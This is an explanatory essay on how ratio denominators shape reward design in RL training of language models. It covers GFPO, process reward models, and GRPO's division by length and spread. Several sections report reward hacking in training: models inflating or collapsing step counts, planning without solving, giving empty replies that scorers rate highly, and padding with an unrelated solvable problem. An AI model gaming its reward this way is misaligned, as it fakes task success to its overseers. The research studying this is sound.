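Regulators as well as companies can cause such a change in mix. In November 2026 the DMV banned Waymo's cars from California's state freeways after recent incidents, saying that they posed an "imminent hazard" there (Kelety, 2026, *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*). Any comparison of Waymo's overall crash rate before and after the ban will need to account for the change in roads. If the comparison adjusts only for road and place, the company can still lower its rate by driving in easier weather or at quieter hours.

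### Clicks, queries and sessions

Website experiments can change a denominator by accident. When Microsoft moved a block of links higher on the MSN home page, the block's click-through rate fell, but the rate for the whole page hardly changed because other blocks lost clicks. Dmitriev and colleagues recommend always showing the numerator and denominator beside the ratio. They suggest splitting the data until some part is comparable if the denominators differ between two versions of a page. In the experiment where links opened in new tabs, that meant excluding reloads from the back button and comparing the loading times of the other visits.

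Another Microsoft experiment shows how a plausible ratio can reward a fault. Bing, the company's search engine, had two main long-term goals, which were its share of all searches and its revenue per search. *Trustworthy Online Controlled Experiments* (Kohavi, Deng and colleagues, 2012) describes a bug that gave users very poor results. Searches per user rose by more than 10% and revenue per user by more than 30%, because people had to search again and clicked on more advertisements. Those figures imply that revenue per search rose by about 18%, so Bing had improved when judged by its goals.

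Kohavi and colleagues broke the number of monthly queries into three parts:

queries = users × sessions per user × queries per session

Queries per session is hard to interpret, because a low number can mean that users found the answer quickly or that they gave up. A session is a period of searching that ends after 30 minutes without activity. Kohavi and colleagues instead chose sessions per user as the key measure, reasoning that satisfied users come back. Its denominator is also safer, since the experimenters decide how many users see each version. The numerator is still somewhat ambiguous, because a user who gives up and tries the same search an hour later adds two sessions to the count.

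### Correct answers per token

Each token takes computing time and energy and makes users wait, so designers have reason to want fewer of them. That makes correct answers per token easier to defend than a ratio whose denominator counts something the designer wants, such as patients treated. Measured run time can also be a denominator, but a program that can interfere with the clock or the timing code can lower it without running any faster.

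Reinforcement learning often makes a model's reasoning much longer. *Sample More to Think Less* (Shrivastava, Awadallah and colleagues, 2025) introduces Group Filtered Policy Optimization (GFPO), a variant of GRPO that aims to limit this growth. In one version, the model writes 16 answers to each problem and a filter keeps the 8 with the highest reward per token. Training then compares the ordinary rewards of those 8 answers and ignores the rest. Reward per token is used only to select answers, and this is separate from any division by length in the training loss.

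This separation avoids the incentive to ramble that a ratio creates when wrong answers earn negative rewards. The filter lets some long wrong answers through, but they earn a lower ordinary reward than the correct answers beside them, so training makes them less likely. Shrivastava and colleagues credit this extra pressure with removing padding that a filter based only on length would miss.

The experiment trained Phi-4-reasoning, a 14-billion-parameter model that had not yet had reinforcement learning, on mathematics problems. Each cell shows accuracy and average length in tokens.

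| Test | Before reinforcement learning | GRPO | GFPO, reward per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 64.2%, 10,900 | 72.4%, 14,800 | 69.5%, 12,000 |
| AIME 2024 (mathematics) | 72.2%, 10,100 | 77.7%, 13,300 | 76.4%, 10,600 |
| Omni-MATH (mathematics) | 84.7%, 9,600 | 86.0%, 12,700 | 87.4%, 10,100 |
| GPQA (science) | 67.0%, 6,600 | 67.5%, 10,700 | 68.5%, 7,500 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 57.7%, 10,300 | 56.7%, 13,900 | 57.0%, 11,000 |
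| Average | 69.2%, 9,500 | 72.1%, 13,000 | 71.7%, 10,200 |

On average, GFPO removed about 80% of the length that GRPO had added, and accuracy was only 0.4 points lower. Much of the removed text was repetition. On one geometry problem, the GRPO model calculated the same area six times and the GFPO model once. Tokens per answer doesn't include the extra compute GFPO used in training, where it generated 16 answers per problem and GRPO generated 8. Developers pay for that compute once, while shorter answers save money every time someone uses the model.

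Using correct answers per token as the final score would have led to a different choice. Dividing average accuracy by average length gives 7.3 percentage points per 1,000 tokens before reinforcement learning, 5.5 after GRPO and 7.0 after GFPO. The original model scores highest despite being the least accurate, because the ratio heavily penalizes every extra token. A designer who wanted the additional correct answers would have to use the ratio only as a filter, as Shrivastava and colleagues did, or set the penalty per token directly.

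### Do hard problems lose out?

Hard problems need more tokens, so a filter that favours short answers might teach the model to stop too soon. Ranking by reward per token gives some protection because, if correct answers earn positive rewards and wrong ones negative rewards, every correct answer ranks above every wrong one, regardless of length. When only two of 16 attempts succeed, this filter keeps both, but a filter that chose the shortest answers could discard them.

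The results on AIME 2025 fit this. On the easiest quarter of problems, GFPO removed all the length that GRPO had added and made answers shorter than the original model's. On the hardest quarter, it removed 56.5% of the added length. Some of that length probably didn't help, since on 72% of the problems that a GRPO-trained model got right on some attempts and wrong on others, its longer answers were more likely to be wrong.

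Accuracy is harder to judge. Shrivastava and colleagues found no statistically significant loss on any test, but AIME 2025 has only 30 problems, too few to rule out that the 2.9-point gap is a real loss. The model solved 21 of the 30 problems at least 70% of the time when trained with GRPO, and 18 when trained with GFPO. On the hardest problems, GFPO's accuracy also dropped steeply among its longest answers. Shrivastava and colleagues suggest that the filter left the model too few long answers to learn from.

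Another version of GFPO ranks answers by length alone but keeps 4 of 16 on easy problems and up to 8 of 16 on hard ones. On the hardest quarter of AIME 2025, it scored 27.0%, against 26.6% for GRPO, and removed 60% of the added length. It was slightly less accurate than GRPO on the next-hardest quarter, where long answers were more often correct.

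## Reasoning steps as the denominator

If a reward depends only on the final answer, a solution that goes wrong in its last line earns the same as one that is wrong from the start. *Save the Good Prefix* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) examined 3,000 failed solutions to mathematics problems. In 88% of them, at least one correct step came before the first error, and on average 34% of the steps came before it.

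A *process reward model* gives credit for such steps. *VersaPRM* (2025) defines it as a model that scores every step of a solution between 0 and 1. Some are trained on steps that people have marked right or wrong, and others on estimates of how often a partial solution leads to the right answer.

Developers then combine the step scores, usually by taking their sum, mean, minimum or last value. *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) argues that the choice depends on what the scores represent. The minimum is reasonable if each score is the chance that a step is correct. If each score is instead the chance of reaching the right answer from that point, the last one already reflects the whole solution. *The Bidirectional Process Reward Model* (2025) uses the minimum because a single error invalidates a proof, although the mean did slightly better.

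Those comparisons used the scores to choose among finished solutions, so the model that wrote the solutions could not adapt to the scoring rule as it can during training.

### Where one step ends and the next begins

A solution has to be split into steps before a process reward model can score them. The split usually follows markers written by the model that produced the solution, such as tags, "Step 1" labels, headings or blank lines. *Giving Credit Where It's Due* (2026) split two models' responses at blank lines. One model produced about 16 steps of 77 tokens each. The other model's responses were longer and had a median of 174 steps, with a median step length of only 22 tokens.

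The model can therefore change where it divides its reasoning into steps, much as it can split or merge claims. Suppose a solution has ten steps, and the first eight are correct and the last two are wrong. Each correct step scores 1 and each wrong step scores 0.

| How the model writes the solution | Steps | Sum | Mean | Minimum | Last |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten steps | 10 | 8 | 8/10 = 0.80 | 0 | 0 |
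| Each correct step cut into three | 26 | 24 | 24/26 = 0.92 | 0 | 0 |
| Everything merged into one step, which the scorer accepts | 1 | 1 | 1/1 = 1.00 | 1 | 1 |
| Only the first step, then a stop | 1 | 1 | 1/1 = 1.00 | 1 | 1 |

The mathematics is the same in the first three rows. The sum triples when the model splits its correct steps into smaller ones, which is why designers often prefer the mean. *rePIRL* (2026), for example, uses the average process reward instead of the total to reduce reward hacking. But the mean also rises when steps are split, and rises further when they are merged. The minimum and the last value don't change with extra correct steps, but they still reward merging or stopping early. Merging raises the reward only if the scorer misses the errors inside the long step, so the size of the problem depends on how well the scorer detects them.

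### Step inflation

*ScalePRM* (Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues, 2025) tested several ways of using step scores in training. A 14-billion-parameter model scored each step, and wrote an explanation before marking it correct or incorrect. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B using GRPO on 17,000 mathematics problems, with 16 solutions to each, after first training it to put each step in its own pair of tags.

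One of their rewards included the share of correct steps:

reward = 0.4 × k/n + 0.6 × verdict

Here n is the number of steps, k is the number the scorer marks correct, and the verdict is 1 if the scorer accepts the final answer and 0 otherwise. During training, the reward and the number of steps rose together. One problem asked for the sum of all number bases above 9 in which 17 divides 97. The model solved it in 19 steps at round 80 of training and in 39 at round 270. Both solutions reached the correct answer, 70, but the later one used separate steps for remarks, for example that 17 is a number in base b.

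If the scorer marks one step wrong, raising the share of correct steps from 18/19 to 38/39 adds only 0.011 to the reward. However, when all 16 solutions to a problem get the same verdict, their advantages depend only on that share.

Rahman and colleagues compared four designs by average accuracy on three mathematics tests, MATH-500, AIME 2024 and AIME 2025:

| Design | Use of the step marks | Accuracy | Effect on steps |
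|---|---|---|---|
| Process-Aware | None; the reward is the final verdict | 41.13% | No direct incentive |
| Step-Augmented | Adds the share of correct steps, k/n | Lowest of the four | Inflation |
| Global Step-Reward | Divides each step's reward by the number of steps | 41.19% | Collapse into one step, unless penalized |
| Selective Advantage | Gives credit or blame only to steps whose marks agree with it | 44.0% | Inflation, unless penalized |

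Under Selective Advantage, a solution that scores above its group's average earns credit only for its correct steps, and one that scores below the average loses credit only for its wrong steps. This method does not divide by the number of steps, but it still needed a penalty on that number. Without the penalty, solutions kept gaining steps, and the scorer found few errors in the long ones. Almost every step in a successful solution then kept its credit, so selecting steps by correctness had little effect.

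The ranking at the top is uncertain. Selective Advantage led by only 2.8 points on the three-test average, and solving one more of the 30 problems in either AIME test would raise that average by 1.1 points. The evidence is clearer that step marks are not essential, since training on the final verdict alone did as well as Global Step-Reward and beat the 38% reached by training on known correct answers.

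The verdict could also be gamed. In one response, the model failed a problem about a morning walk, then added an unrelated matrix multiplication that it could solve, and the scorer gave the whole response 1.0. Rahman and colleagues then prevented this kind of padding by allowing only one answer, with nothing after it.

Liu and colleagues saw step inflation even though their reward used no ratio of steps. They used a process reward model only to find the first wrong step in a failed solution, and rewarded all the text before it. Suppose a step of 100 tokens has a mistake in its last 20. The whole step counts as wrong, but if the model being trained splits it into five equal steps, the first 80 tokens earn a reward. The number of steps rose substantially. Liu and colleagues then ended the rewarded text earlier by the length of the question, and the number of steps fell.

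They also tested two rewards that divide by the number of steps. The table gives average accuracy on eight mathematics tests.

| Reward | Qwen3-4B-Base | Qwen3-8B-Base | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final answer only | 33.7% | 36.6% | 42.9% |
| Final answer and mean step score | 31.8% | 35.2% | 39.8% |
| Final answer and, if it is wrong, the share of steps before the first error | 32.4% | 35.0% | 43.1% |
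| Final answer and the shortened correct opening | 35.4% | 38.0% | 44.8% |

Adding the mean step score made all three models worse than ignoring the steps did. Re-cutting may not be the reason, because step scores are noisy and both ratios give every token in a response the same credit, whether before or after the mistake.

### Collapse into a single step

Global Step-Reward gives each correct step in an n-step solution +1/n and each wrong step −1/n. Without a penalty, the model learned to put its entire solution into one pair of tags, as a single step. Rahman and colleagues explain that a single accepted step earns 1, while each correct step of a longer solution earns only a fraction of that. The scorer still tried to read the single step as several, but it typically marked the first part correct, which was enough to earn the reward.

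Dilution can't be the whole explanation, because the method adds up the step rewards, and ten correct steps at 0.1 make 1, the same as a single correct step at 1. The method also subtracts the average step reward from every step, so a ten-step solution has it subtracted ten times. If that average is 0.08, the opening of a ten-step solution gets a credit of 10 × (0.10 − 0.08) = 0.2 before rescaling, while a one-step solution gets 1 − 0.08 = 0.92.

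Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Summation*, had already identified this bias in their own method, PURE. When they subtracted the average reward per step, responses with more steps lost more, even if their total rewards were equal. Blank lines separated the steps, so the model could reduce the count by leaving them out, and it eventually wrote one step with an enormous number of tokens. In one such response, it worked at length on the median of a triangle and got √545 (about 23.3) instead of 30. Cheng and colleagues fixed the bias by calculating the baseline per token and dividing by the maximum response length, a constant the model cannot change.

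The number of steps can also fall for other reasons. *ExpRL* (2026) split solutions into steps at headings, which appeared in 98.3% of the original model's responses. After training with process rewards, many responses had one heading or none. *ExpRL* attributes this mainly to a separate length penalty, because the number of headings stayed much more varied in a run without it. But that run also used a different model, so the comparison doesn't establish the cause.

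### From the sum to the minimum

In ordinary reinforcement learning, the credit for a step is the sum of its own reward and all later ones, often with more distant rewards discounted. Every extra step with a positive score therefore adds to the credit of the steps before it. Cheng and colleagues found that their scorer gave higher scores to steps that planned a solution, so the model learned to plan without solving. When asked to compute a trigonometric expression, it wrote seven steps about which identities to use and never put in the numbers. Training of Qwen2.5-Math-7B collapsed at round 25. By round 80, the model's average score on five tests was about 30%, compared with 39.5% before training.

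PURE replaces the sum of the step scores with their minimum. Every step up to and including the worst one gets the worst step's score as its credit, and later steps get nothing. In practice, the method multiplies each score r by a weight proportional to e^(−r/0.1) and adds the results. Scores of 0.9, 0.2 and 0.8 give a total of 0.202, close to their minimum of 0.2. An extra step that scores well barely changes this total, which removes most of the incentive to add planning steps.

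With the minimum, training stayed stable for more than 200 rounds and the average rose to 49.3%, compared with 48.3% for training on known final answers. On MATH-500, the process rewards reached the same accuracy in about 30% as many rounds, which explains why developers keep trying to make them work.

An agent rewarded for good intermediate actions can also neglect the result. *When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts* (2026) describes a video-editing agent that kept gathering evidence but often stopped before committing to a final result. After round 30, its process reward rose while its outcome reward fell. In response, the developers reduced the weight of the process reward to zero between rounds 20 and 30. With this change, the agent averaged 0.568 on three types of task, compared with 0.559 when trained on outcomes alone, so the process reward had little effect on the final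 score.

### What the minimum leaves open

When the reward is the lowest step score, a model cannot raise it by adding steps but can raise it by leaving steps out. The process reward model in PURE scores each step using only that step and the text before it, so stopping early does not change the scores of the steps already written. Their lowest score is therefore never below the lowest score in the full response.

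The model that Cheng and colleagues trained with the minimum began to exploit this at round 270. Such models end up giving empty or irrelevant replies, such as "Thank you", which the scorer rates highly. Cheng and colleagues concluded that reward hacking is inevitable when training relies only on this type of process reward model.

*Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) repeated the training with different scorers, and the results varied:

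| Scorer | Model under training | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on human marks for each step | All three models tested | Empty or nearly empty replies |
| Trained without human marks | Qwen2.5-7B | One correct opening step, then a stop |
| Trained on marks from the scorer above | Qwen2.5-7B | A full solution in one long step |
| Trained without human marks | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B and 7B | No sign of hacking in 532 rounds |

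The single opening steps were correct and scored between 0.94 and 0.99, but they didn't give the reader the answer. Writing a full solution as one step does less harm because the reader still gets all of it, but the scorer can no longer locate an error within it. The last row suggests that "inevitable" was too strong, though a longer run might still have ended in hacking.

Cheng and colleagues recommend adding rewards for correct final answers on about a tenth of the problems. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, this raised average accuracy on five tests from 49.3% to 53.3% and kept training stable. Nearly all of the gain came from AMC23, a test of 40 problems, where accuracy rose from 60.0% to 82.5%. The average of the other four rose by only 0.6 points. Two other models gained 2 and 3 points overall. In *Unsupervised Process Reward Models*, adding final-answer rewards did not reliably delay hacking, and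 in one case hacking began earlier.

### Cutting steps by a fixed rule

A designer can stop using the model's own marks, such as blank lines, as step boundaries. *Stepwise Penalization for Length-Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) splits solutions into steps by a token budget, so adding or removing a blank line no longer creates or removes a step. A step earns a reward only if it raises the model's confidence in the correct answer above its previous highest level, so a step that repeats earlier work earns nothing. This reward requires a known correct answer, which many tasks do not have.

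*Giving Credit Where It's Due* keeps blank lines as step boundaries but merges neighbouring short steps when a response has too many. The step annotations were fully reliable with up to 100 steps per response, but reliability fell to 0.71 when the fragments were left unmerged. Capping the number of steps therefore limits how much a model can inflate its step count and makes the annotations more reliable. It doesn't stop a model from writing its whole response as a single step.

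## Length and spread as divisors in GRPO

Developers choose denominators such as the number of claims or steps when they design a reward. GRPO adds two more, the length of the response and the spread of rewards in the group. It divides by both even if the reward is simply 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so training uses a ratio even when the developer didn't design one.

Researchers at DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, introduced GRPO in 2024. For each prompt, the model writes a group of G responses. Response i has Lᵢ tokens and earns a reward Rᵢ, and all its tokens get the same advantage:

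Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − mean reward in the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group's rewards

The standard deviation, a measure of spread, is the square root of the average squared distance from the mean. Training then maximizes the average, over all prompts, of

(1/G) Σᵢ (1/Lᵢ) Σₜ min(ρᵢₜAᵢ, clip(ρᵢₜ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)Aᵢ)

Σᵢ sums over the responses, and Σₜ sums over the tokens of one response. The ratio ρ is the probability that the model now gives a token, divided by the probability it gave that token when it wrote the response. Clipping removes the incentive to move ρ more than ε away from 1, which limits how much one batch of responses can change the model. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen et al., 2025) showed that a formula meant to maximize the average reward should not divide by Lᵢ or by the standard deviation.

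### Dividing by length

The ordinary policy gradient, which Shen, Luo and colleagues (2026) derive step by step in *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization*, is the average of

R × ∇ log π(response)

Here π(response) is the probability of the response, and ∇ log π(response) is the direction in which to change the model's parameters to make that response more likely. The reward R scales the size of the change.

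Suppose the model has not changed since it wrote the responses. Every ρ is then 1 and clipping has no effect. The gradient of a token's ρ is the gradient of its log probability, and the log probabilities of the tokens add up to the log probability of the whole response. Leaving aside the constant 1/G, each response therefore contributes

(Aᵢ/Lᵢ) × ∇ log π(response i)

This is the ordinary policy gradient with the advantage divided by length in place of the reward.

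Dividing by length turns an advantage of −1 into −0.005 at 200 tokens and −0.0005 at 2,000, so training penalises a short wrong answer ten times as heavily per token as a long one. This favours shorter right answers and longer wrong ones, because dividing by a larger number shrinks penalties as well as rewards.

The numerator is negative because GRPO subtracts the group's mean. In an ordinary policy gradient, subtracting a constant b from every reward doesn't change the average gradient, because the probabilities of all possible responses always sum to 1. But after division by the response's length L, the subtracted amount is b/L, which varies with length. It acts as a larger penalty on shorter responses, whether they are right or wrong.

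Within a group, the pressure to lengthen wrong answers and the pressure to shorten right ones partly cancel. One more token changes A/L by about −A/L², and the advantages in a group sum to zero, so the two pressures are equal in total if all the answers are the same length. Average length may then hardly change even as wrong answers get longer and right ones get shorter. When every answer to a problem is wrong, all the advantages are zero, so dividing by length has no effect.

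### Dr. GRPO and the length of wrong answers

Response length attracted attention because of DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which DeepSeek trained by reinforcement learning without first giving it worked examples. Its responses grew longer throughout training, and many researchers took this as a sign that it was learning to check and correct itself. Liu, Chen and colleagues suspected that the division by length caused some of the growth.

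They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on competition problems from the MATH dataset, with a reward of 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise. One run used GRPO, and the other used their own version, Dr. GRPO ("GRPO Done Right"), which drops the division by spread and divides by a constant, such as the maximum number of tokens allowed, instead of the response's length.

In both runs, responses grew longer as the reward rose. With GRPO they kept growing after the reward had almost stopped improving, but with Dr. GRPO they did not. On five mathematics tests, Dr. GRPO's wrong answers were substantially shorter than GRPO's, and accuracy did not fall. These results fit the derivation well, but the experiment changed the divisions by length and spread at the same time, so it does not show how much of the difference came from the length division alone.

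Liu, Chen and colleagues then looked at five open-source implementations of PPO (Proximal Policy Optimization), an older method. All five divided by length, although PPO's formula does not. The researchers suspect that programmers carried the habit over from pretraining, where every sequence has the same length and averaging over tokens just divides by a constant. Two groups that had reproduced the growth in length with PPO were therefore using code with the same bias.

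DAPO (Decoupled Clip and Dynamic Sampling Policy Optimization) instead divides by the total number of tokens in the group. The table shows each token's weight when a group has one right answer of 200 tokens and one wrong answer of 2,000, with advantages of +1 and −1.

| Divisor | Token in the right answer | Token in the wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Each answer's own length (GRPO) | +0.0025 | −0.00025 |
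| All tokens in the group (DAPO) | +0.00045 | −0.00045 |
| A constant of 4,000 tokens | +0.000125 | −0.000125 |

Only the comparison within each row matters, because the learning rate can make up for the overall scale. DAPO and the constant divisor both weight every token in the group equally. The model can still change DAPO's divisor by varying the length of its responses, but a single response has little effect. In a group of 16 responses with 2,000 tokens each, doubling the length of one wrong answer halves the weight on its tokens under GRPO and reduces it by 6% under DAPO.

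*On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* (Nohara, Nakamura and Yokota, 2026) compared the two divisors and found that the effect depends on the model. With GRPO's divisor, training was unstable on Qwen3-1.7B-Base, and wrong answers became much longer than right ones. Training was stable on DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, which had already learned to write long solutions. The Qwen3 model's answers to a single prompt varied far more in length, with a standard deviation of 1.10 times their mean, compared with 0.45 for the DeepSeek model, so dividing by length makes the weights of its answers differ much more.

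### Later tests of the length effect

If negative advantages cause the lengthening, it should disappear when a model trains only on its right answers. Samineni, Kalwar and colleagues (2025) tested this in *RL in Name Only?* with Qwen-2.5-1.5B on Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. With GRPO, wrong answers got shorter at first and then much longer. The same happened with a simpler method that made right answers more probable and wrong ones less probable. When the simpler method used only right answers, wrong answers stayed about as long as right ones.

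This supports the explanation, but leaving out the wrong answers removes everything the model could learn from them, as well as their division by length. Accuracy on Countdown was 53.6% for the model trained only on right answers and 65.9% for the one trained on both. *Dissecting Long Reasoning Models* (Mu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) found that training a 1.5-billion-parameter model only on its wrong answers raised accuracy on AIME 2024 from 28.8% to almost 35%, close to the 36.4% reached with both kinds. The paper reports that its findings hold despite GRPO's length bias. Changing the divisor is a better remedy than discarding the wrong answers, because the model can still learn from them.

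Changing the divisor does not always improve accuracy. Hou (2026), in *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs*, trained a 1-billion-parameter model on primary-school arithmetic problems and varied the divisions one at a time. Ordinary GRPO reached 52.6%, and Dr. GRPO reached 52.9% and 54.4% in two runs that differed only in their random seed. Dr. GRPO's average lead of about 1 point is smaller than the 1.5-point difference between its two runs. However, answers in Hou's main experiment averaged fewer than 140 tokens, which limited how much dividing by length could distort training.

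The most direct challenge comes from Liu, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization*. They agree that GRPO has the bias but call its effect on training "not very significant", because right and wrong answers contribute about equally to each update. They argue that the same division does much more damage in GSPO (Group Sequence Policy Optimization), which replaces the ratio for each token with one for the whole response:

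s = (new probability of the response ÷ old probability)^(1/L)

The exponent 1/L puts the division by length back into the gradient. GSPO also clips whole responses, and with the usual settings it clips more wrong answers than right ones. Right answers then dominate the update, and wrong answers no longer balance their push towards shorter responses. In otherwise identical runs on Qwen2.5-VL-7B-Instruct, a model that reads images as well as text, responses got longer with GRPO and collapsed to short ones with GSPO.

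Their method, LUSPO, multiplies each response's term by its length, which cancels the division. They compared it with GSPO on text-only mathematics:

| Model and method | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | Average response length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Base, GSPO | 11.8% | 11.2% | 2,611 tokens |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Base, LUSPO | 14.7% | 13.9% | 3,940 tokens |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct, GSPO | 76.7% | 59.2% | 6,757 tokens |
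| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct, LUSPO | 83.6% | 76.3% | 11,014 tokens |

Here the division made answers too short, whereas in the Dr. GRPO experiment it made wrong answers too long. Both results follow from the same formula, and the direction depends on whether right or wrong answers carry more weight in the update. These text-only tests did not include GRPO. On six tests with images, LUSPO averaged 45.6%, GRPO 44.0%, and GSPO, the method whose answer length collapsed, 43.6%.

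### Separating useful length from the rest

LUSPO's results suggest that longer responses can also reflect better reasoning. Liu, Yin and colleagues found that GSPO's length collapse disappeared when they added harder mathematics problems to the training data without changing the loss. Because average length can change for different reasons, a rise or fall is weak evidence of anything by itself.

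To measure how much length is useful, Nohara and colleagues trained three models with different length penalties and plotted accuracy against average answer length. In many cases accuracy rose to a peak and then levelled off or fell. On AIME 2024, the best version of Qwen3-4B-Base scored 24.7% with about 6,600 tokens per answer, while the version without a penalty scored 19.5% with more than 12,000. But on AIME 2025, the hardest of their mathematics tests, accuracy kept rising with length for two of the three models.

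As responses grew longer past the peak, a model's most common answer was correct on more and more problems, but its individual attempts scattered more widely around that answer. A user who takes a vote among many attempts would therefore want longer responses than one who asks only once.

Length alone is also weak evidence of self-correction. Liu, Chen and colleagues found that responses from DeepSeek-V3-Base already contained phrases such as "wait" and "aha" before DeepSeek used reinforcement learning to train it into R1-Zero. R1-Zero's responses with such self-reflection were not necessarily more accurate.

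The difference in length between right and wrong answers is a better sign of the loss's effect, because dividing by length favors shorter right answers and longer wrong ones. But hard problems also produce longer answers and more mistakes, so isolating the effect still requires a comparison run with a constant divisor.

Wrong answers can also grow longer for other reasons. Nohara and colleagues tried to reproduce the version of GFPO that keeps only the 8 shortest of 16 answers. For both models they tried, responses got longer than in ordinary DAPO training. They suggest that discarding long answers also removes the long wrong ones that training would otherwise have made less likely. GRPO penalizes long wrong answers weakly, while this version of GFPO doesn't penalize many of them at all.

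### Dividing by spread

With rewards of 1 and 0 and k right answers among G, the standard deviation is √(k(G − k))/G. The advantage of a right answer is then √((G − k)/k), and that of a wrong answer is −√(k/(G − k)). For groups of eight:

| Right answers | Right answer's advantage | Wrong answer's advantage | Right, without the division | Wrong, without the division |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 8 | 2.65 | −0.38 | 0.875 | −0.125 |
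| 4 of 8 | 1.00 | −1.00 | 0.500 | −0.500 |
| 7 of 8 | 0.38 | −2.65 | 0.125 | −0.875 |

A rare success or a rare failure therefore gets a large advantage. Liu, Chen and colleagues call this a difficulty bias, because very hard and very easy questions get more weight than the rest.

Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, calculated the size of the bias. A group's effect on the model is proportional to its standard deviation under GRPO, and to the square of its standard deviation without dividing by the standard deviation. A group with one right answer in eight has 66% of the effect of an evenly split group under GRPO, and 44% without the division. Evenly split groups still have the largest effect under GRPO, but by a smaller margin.

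In large groups, dividing by the spread is equivalent to maximizing 2 arcsin √p instead of p, where p is the chance of answering the prompt correctly. Both rise with p, so the division changes the priorities among prompts but not the aim for any single prompt. It multiplies the weight of a small gain in p by 4.6 when the model answers correctly 5% of the time, but only by 2 when it does so half the time.

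This may even be an advantage. Bay and Yearick simulated training on 6,000 prompts, with difficulties taken from a real set of math problems and groups of eight responses. Very easy and very hard prompts supplied 17.0% of the training signal with the division, up from 14.3% without it. On the quarter of prompts that were hardest at the start, the average success rate reached 99% with the division and 88% without it. But the simulation gave each prompt its own policy. In a language model, progress on one problem can help or harm performance on others, so the result may not carry over.

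The two aims can also diverge when a response's reward depends on the other responses in its group. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) studied a bonus for diverse answers. Dividing by the spread shifted the predicted final balance between two answers by up to 0.19 on a scale from 0 to 1, and trained 9-billion-parameter models ended within 0.01 of the prediction. In this case, the division changed the result of training as well as its speed.

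Investment managers have a stronger reason to manipulate a spread, because the Sharpe ratio divides a fund's average excess return by the standard deviation of those returns. *Portfolio Performance Manipulation and Manipulation-proof Performance Measures* (Goetzmann, Ingersoll and colleagues, 2007) showed that managers can game this ratio and other popular measures. Suppose a fund has excess returns of 2%, 4%, 6% and 28% in four years. Its average is 10%, its standard deviation is 10.5% and its ratio is 0.95. If the manager gives away 20 percentage points of the best year, the average falls to 5% but the standard deviation falls to 2.2%, so the ratio more than doubles to 2.24. In practice, a manager can sell call options, which give the buyer any gains above a set price in return for a fee. The fund's ratio would rise even if the fee were zero.

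GRPO doesn't reward a model for narrowing the spread in this way, because the advantages in a group average zero whatever the spread is. But dividing by a smaller spread magnifies the remaining differences in reward, however small.

### How a bonus of 0.01 takes over

Suppose a developer adds 0.01 to the reward for any short answer, as a mild encouragement to be brief. The results for groups of eight are:

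| Group | Short answers | Long answers |
|---|---|---|
| Four right (two of them short), four wrong and long | Right: 1.01 | Right: 0.99; wrong: −1.00 |
| All right, four short | 1.00 | −1.00 |
| All right, one short | 2.65 | −0.38 |
| All wrong, four short | 1.00 | −1.00 |

Being short raises an answer's advantage by only 0.02 when the group contains both right and wrong answers, but by 2 when all the answers are right. That is as large as the difference between right and wrong in an evenly split group. The advantages in the last three rows would be the same if the bonus were 0.0001 instead of 0.01. Without dividing by the spread, being short would raise the advantage by 0.01 in every group.

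Bay and Yearick calculate from Llama-3.1-8B's success rates on more than 215,000 mathematics problems that 44% of groups of eight answers would be all right or all wrong. The model learns nothing from these groups when the only reward is for correctness. If any secondary reward is added, it alone determines what the model learns from them.

For problems the model always solves, this may be what the developer wants. Mu and colleagues deliberately added a length reward for correct answers on easy problems. It shortened a 1.5-billion-parameter model's responses by 25.8% on average, compared with 5.6% from a cap of 8,192 tokens alone. With a tighter cap of 4,096 tokens and the same reward, responses were 20.1% shorter and average accuracy fell from 62.8% to 60.8%. A bonus that also goes to wrong answers is harder to defend, because on problems the model never solves, it teaches the model to give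 short wrong answers when longer attempts might eventually have found a solution.

Dividing by the spread inflates small bonuses, but it can also protect training from a noisy grader. Hou made a grader give the wrong verdict 10% of the time, which shrank the expected difference in reward between right and wrong answers from 1 to 0.8. Dividing by the spread cancels this shrinkage, and so does the optimizer, the program that turns gradients into parameter changes. Training achieved 91% of its normal improvement in one run and 106% in the other. A developer who removes the division therefore loses some protection against changes in the reward's scale.

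### Normalizing several rewards

Developers increasingly train on several rewards at once, such as correctness, format and length. They usually add the rewards up and apply GRPO to the total. *GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) points out that this discards information. Suppose two responses are scored on two rewards, each 0 or 1. If one response earns nothing, the other gets the same advantage whether it earns one reward or both, because dividing by the standard deviation of only two totals leaves just the sign of their difference.

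GDPO (Group reward-Decoupled Normalization Policy Optimization) divides each reward by its own spread and then adds the results. A response that earns both rewards now gets twice the advantage of one that earns a single reward. A final step rescales the advantages across the whole batch of prompts.

It therefore matters where the weight is applied. If a developer adds a length bonus of 0.01 to the reward, GDPO divides the bonus by its own spread, which makes it as strong as correctness in every group where lengths differ. Liu, Dong and colleagues instead apply weights after this division. A length weight of 0.01 then produces an advantage of only about 0.01, even when every answer is right, so the bonus stays as small as the developer intended.

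They tested the methods on Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, which had to call software tools correctly and in a required format. The figures are averages of five runs:

| Method | Accuracy | Correct format |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 17.9% | 4.7% |
| GRPO | 30.2% | 76.3% |
| GRPO without division by spread | 29.3% | 0% |
| GDPO | 32.8% | 80.7% |

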